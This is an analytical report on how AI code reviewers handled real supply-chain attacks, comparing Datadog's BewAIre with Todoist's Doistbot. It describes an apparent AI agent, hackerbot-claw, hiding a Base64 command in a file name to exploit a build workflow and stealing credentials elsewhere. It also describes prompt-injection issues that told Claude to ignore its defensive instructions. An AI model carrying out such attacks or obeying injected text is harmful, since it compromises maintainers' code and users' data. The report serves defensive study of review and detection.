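BewAIre faced a live attack on 27 February 2026. A GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, was probing public projects for weaknesses in their automated builds. Hamsen and colleagues count 16 pull requests, two issues (user reports about a project) and eight comments from the account across nine repositories in four days. Two of the pull requests went to datadog-iac-scanner, a public Datadog project.

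The first of these added a file to a documentation folder and hid a Base64-encoded command in the file's name. One of the project's workflows, the automated jobs that run when code changes, copied the names of changed documentation files into a script, so the build machine treated a command inside a name as part of the script. Once decoded, the command downloaded another program from the attacker's server and ran it.

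BewAIre flagged the change as malicious without being told that an attack was under way. The security company StepSecurity identified the campaign two days later, on 1 March, so BewAIre can't have relied on published reports of it. This makes the verdict much better evidence of detection than the verdicts on tj-actions and Nx.

It was also a fairly easy case. A documentation file has no legitimate reason to have an encoded command in its name, so the name was very strong evidence of malice. The reviewer's main difficulty was noticing it among the changed lines. The browser cookie attack that Wang and colleagues planted was much harder to recognise, because each edit had a plausible innocent explanation.

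By this time BewAIre had two stages. If they worked as Datadog describes elsewhere, the filter must have flagged the change as suspicious and the stronger model confirmed it within 33 seconds in total. Hamsen and colleagues don't compare the two assessments, so the case doesn't show what the stronger model's investigation added.

The attacker tried again 18 minutes later:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
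| 5:26:25 | The first pull request opens |
| 5:26:42 | The build runs the hidden command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | BewAIre raises an alert |
| 5:44:30 | The second pull request opens |
| 5:44:45 | The build runs the hidden command, this time successfully |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker adds a harmless commit on a new branch |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix for the workflow |

BewAIre flagged the second pull request as well, but neither alert stopped the attack. The first gave Datadog's staff nearly 18 minutes' warning before the command succeeded, little time to investigate an alert, find the faulty workflow and turn it off. A reviewer could have prevented the second attempt only if its verdict had automatically blocked the build.

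Datadog's other precautions, which don't depend on a reviewer recognising an attack, limited the damage. The workflow had permission to write to the repository, but company-wide rules kept the attacker from altering the main branch or from moving version labels as the tj-actions attacker had done. Automated workflows also couldn't create or approve pull requests, and this one had no access to critical secrets.

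### Open commands to a model

About two hours after the first pull request, the same account opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program. A workflow there uses Claude to assign incoming issues to teams. Both issues contained instructions addressed to Claude, an attack known as prompt injection. The instructions in one were to label every open issue, and those in the other were to edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code.

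Claude ignored both sets of instructions. In one response it wrote, "I can see this is a malicious issue attempting to manipulate me", then sorted the issue as usual. Datadog had given it defensive instructions, and the attacker seems to have known some of them, because the injected text specifically told Claude to disregard them. Pillar Security reports that Claude Code also refused an injected instruction within 82 seconds during the campaign.

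Sorting issues is a different task from reviewing code, but in both the model reads text that an attacker may have written. These refusals are encouraging, though there were very few of them and the instructions were not subtle. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker allowed 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure is 58.4% after ten attempts.

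### The theft at Todoist

The Todoist breach began at 14:04 UTC on 22 November 2026, when an attacker started using a stolen credential for the company's code repositories, according to the hour-by-hour account in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026). The attacker altered workflows in three repositories to collect more credentials. Build machines often hold passwords for publishing software or reaching a company's servers, so whoever controls a workflow may be able to take them.

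By 6:06 the next morning, the attacker had a credential with administrator rights over the employee login system. The attacker took over one employee's account, entered Todoist's cloud systems and, early in the afternoon, downloaded email addresses and scrambled passwords for about 6% of users. At 17:01, almost 27 hours after the start, Todoist's monitoring detected an unauthorized administrator account.

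Todoist has confirmed the breach. SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026) quotes the company's notice, and Fadilpašić (2026) reported the confirmation on the technology site TechRadar in *Todoist confirms data breach*. The evidence about the code reviewer is weaker. It comes from posts on X by Todoist's chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, which Faisal (2026) reported on Paktechstan, a small Pakistani news site, in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*.

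According to Faisal, Salihefendić said the reviewer had treated the attacker's changes "like completely normal PRs" (pull requests). In *Todoist Confirms Data Breach* (2026), an earlier summary of the company's incident report, Faisal writes that the attacker changed no application code, so a reviewer looking for faults in the app might have found nothing wrong.

Neither article describes the altered lines or the descriptions that came with them. The attacker may have disguised the workflows, or they may have sent out credentials in plain view, as the Nx commit did. Faisal writes that the changes passed through Todoist's reviewer "without a murmur", but doesn't report whether the reviewer formally approved them or whether a person also looked at them.

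A warning might have come too late anyway, because a changed workflow could collect credentials before anyone merges it if access to workflow secrets isn't restricted. Hamsen and colleagues advise projects to restrict that access so that even people who are allowed to edit the code can't steal secrets by altering a workflow. Todoist has since tightened the permissions of its automated workflows, according to Lazzaroni.

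### The reviewer that passed it

Nineteen days before the attack, *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) described how Todoist's company had built its reviewer, Doistbot. Doistbot carried out about 4,500 reviews a month at an average cost below $2 each, which Prasad put at about a tenth of the price of comparable products from leading AI companies.

The company built Doistbot to complement human review because its engineers couldn't keep up with pull requests. The first version, in August 2025, gave Google's Gemini the diff and a prompt covering the team's conventions, architecture and best practices. Prasad gives two examples of its useful comments, one about a duplicated function and the other about a placeholder left where a workspace's name should have been. Both comments are about code quality and can be made without considering the author's intent.

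A later version of Doistbot could no longer read the repository beyond the diff. Its reviews got worse because it couldn't follow calls between files or reliably apply each project's guidance. Todoist then rebuilt it on top of Pi, a coding agent, added cheaper open models, and began routing reviews to different models to control costs.

This routing makes it hard to say which model missed the attack. Salihefendić said the reviewer "runs on some of the best models right now" and believed one of them was OpenAI's Astra 6.2. But a system that routes reviews by cost might have sent a short change to a workflow file to a cheaper model, so the case isn't good evidence that a leading model read the attacker's code and found it normal.

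Doistbot's low price probably doesn't explain the miss on its own. Datadog estimates that its two-stage screening of whole packages costs an average of 2.5 cents, about 1/80 of $2. But the tasks differ, and Datadog's reviewer spends its whole budget on one question, while a general reviewer spends much of its budget looking for bugs and possible improvements.

### The missing instruction

Salihefendić's main explanation was that the team "didn't have enough guardrails" to make Doistbot look for data exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data to an outside party. Todoist added a check for it at 21:27 Central European Time on 24 November, about 27 hours after its monitoring detected the intruder. According to Faisal, Salihefendić said Doistbot now detects such attempts but that models won't do so "out of the box".

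The first part of this explanation is plausible. The best model in Shao and colleagues' test refused far more malicious projects once its instructions mentioned safety. The models also probably had the relevant knowledge. More than a year before the Todoist breach, PyPI (2025) had described attackers altering workflows in a wide variety of repositories to send publishing tokens to outside servers. A model with knowledge of an attack may still not look for it when checking code style and correctness.

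In SEVRA-BENCH, the three strongest reviewers rejected most of the harmful changes even though the prompt never mentioned security. Strong models can therefore raise security concerns without being asked, so the claim about models in general goes too far. The comparison isn't exact, because these changes weakened the software's defences and didn't steal credentials.

Todoist hasn't published detection or false positive rates for the new check. Its engineers may have tried the check on the attacker's own pull requests, but they already knew what it had to find, so a success would have the same weakness as Datadog's verdicts on tj-actions and Nx. At 4,500 reviews a month, even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 45 false alarms. Some would probably come from ordinary workflows, which often send credentials to outside services for good reasons, such as publishing a release.

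### The trusted account

Salihefendić later added that the reviewer wasn't the root of the problem, because the pull requests came from a trusted developer's account. Todoist's leading theory is that the attacker compromised an employee's device, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

The trusted account gave the attacker permission to change the code, which certainly mattered. It may also have made Doistbot less likely to flag the change, but that depends on whether Doistbot used the author's identity in its review, which Faisal doesn't report.

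Even if the model saw who had submitted a change, that should have given it little evidence of whether the change was malicious. Outsiders can't normally submit changes to a private company repository, so nearly all changes, harmless or malicious, come from employees' accounts. The malicious ones come from dishonest employees or from people who have stolen an account. The likelihood ratio for a change coming from an employee's account is therefore close to 1. A familiar name is more reassuring in a public project, where strangers can also submit changes, but Datadog receives dozens of pull requests from outsiders each week, and most of them are presumably harmless.

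Stolen accounts are common enough that a reviewer should allow for them. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a campaign in which attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories. The article was published nine days before the Todoist breach began, but no source links the two attacks.

A reviewer could make better use of the author's identity by comparing a change with that person's usual work. For example, a developer who normally edits the app's screens might alter workflows in three repositories on a Sunday (22 November was a Sunday). A reviewer that considers each pull request separately would miss the connection between the repositories. Datadog's later version can check an author's history, but Hamsen and colleagues don't say whether this helped with hackerbot-claw. The comparison would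 also reveal less if the developer maintained the builds, because they would have made similar edits before.

### Would a junior developer have noticed?

Salihefendić also said that a junior developer would have raised the alarm. Nobody appears to have tested this. Salihefendić made the remark after learning what the changes did, and malicious code tends to look obvious to people who already know it is malicious. A fair test would mix the three changes with ordinary ones and give them to junior developers who did not know about the attack.

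In a case from earlier in 2026, however, an AI agent flagged a back door that a developer had skimmed past. *Python dev saved from disaster by intuition...and AI* reports that the developer, Imankulov, opened the file and thought it looked like "a regular sloppy file written by a sloppy developer". It contained a web address broken into pieces that looked like test settings, and code that would run anything the server at that address sent back.

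The article's title also credits intuition, so Imankulov may already have been suspicious and asked the agent to look for trouble. If so, the agent had the kind of instruction that Doistbot lacked. The story shows that a human developer can read malicious code and think it is only badly written, but it doesn't show that models are generally better than people at recognising it.

### Comparing the attacks

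| Attack | Disguise | Asked to look for malice? | Apparent author | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions | Base64, misleading message | Yes | Trusted program | Malicious, after the attack was public |
| Nx | None in the code | Yes | Outsider | Malicious, after the attack was public |
| hackerbot-claw | Base64 in a file name | Yes | Outsider | Malicious, during the attack |
| Todoist | Not reported | Not adequately, according to the chief executive | Trusted developer | Normal, during the attack |

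Encoding didn't protect the attackers from BewAIre, and it may have helped expose them. BewAIre listed it as a warning sign in the tj-actions commit, and an encoded command in a file name is stranger than a plain one in a script. The Todoist attacker may have used readable code that looked like ordinary build maintenance, which would be more worrying, but the published accounts don't establish whether this happened.

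The difference in instructions fits the results best, since the only reviewer without an adequate instruction about data theft was the only one to miss the attack. But Doistbot also differed from BewAIre in its models, its software and probably the context it received. BewAIre caught a live attack from a stranger, while Doistbot missed one from a colleague's account. Each reviewer faced only one live attack, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. The tj-actions verdict suggests that a reviewer told to look for malice can flag a change even when its author seems trustworthy, but BewAIre gave that verdict with the advantage of hindsight.

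These four cases are too few and too selectively reported to show how often model reviewers catch attacks. Even if they were a random sample, catching three out of four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. They are far from random, because Datadog sells its reviewer and chose which verdicts to publish, while the Todoist miss became known only because the breach was discovered and the chief executive spoke openly about it. Attacks that a reviewer missed and nobody discovered can't be counted at all.

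The result also depends on what one counts. The hackerbot-claw attack on Datadog consisted of two malicious pull requests, both flagged, and the Todoist attack affected three repositories. If each of those repositories received one malicious pull request, the reviewers caught four changes out of seven, or 57%. Without the two verdicts on public attacks, they caught two out of five.

Only two of the 16 pull requests in the wider hackerbot-claw campaign went to the project where BewAIre caught them, and Hamsen and colleagues don't report whether model reviewers read the other 14. Pillar Security reports that the agent also broke into the automated build system of Aqua Security's Trivy project and stole credentials.

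Todoist could run a more informative test with records it presumably still has. It could run the old version of Doistbot on the attacker's pull requests several times, varying whether the bot is told to look for data theft and whether the pull requests carry the original author's name or a stranger's. That would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the trusted account. Mixing in a few thousand of Todoist's ordinary pull requests would show how many false alarms the instruction causes.
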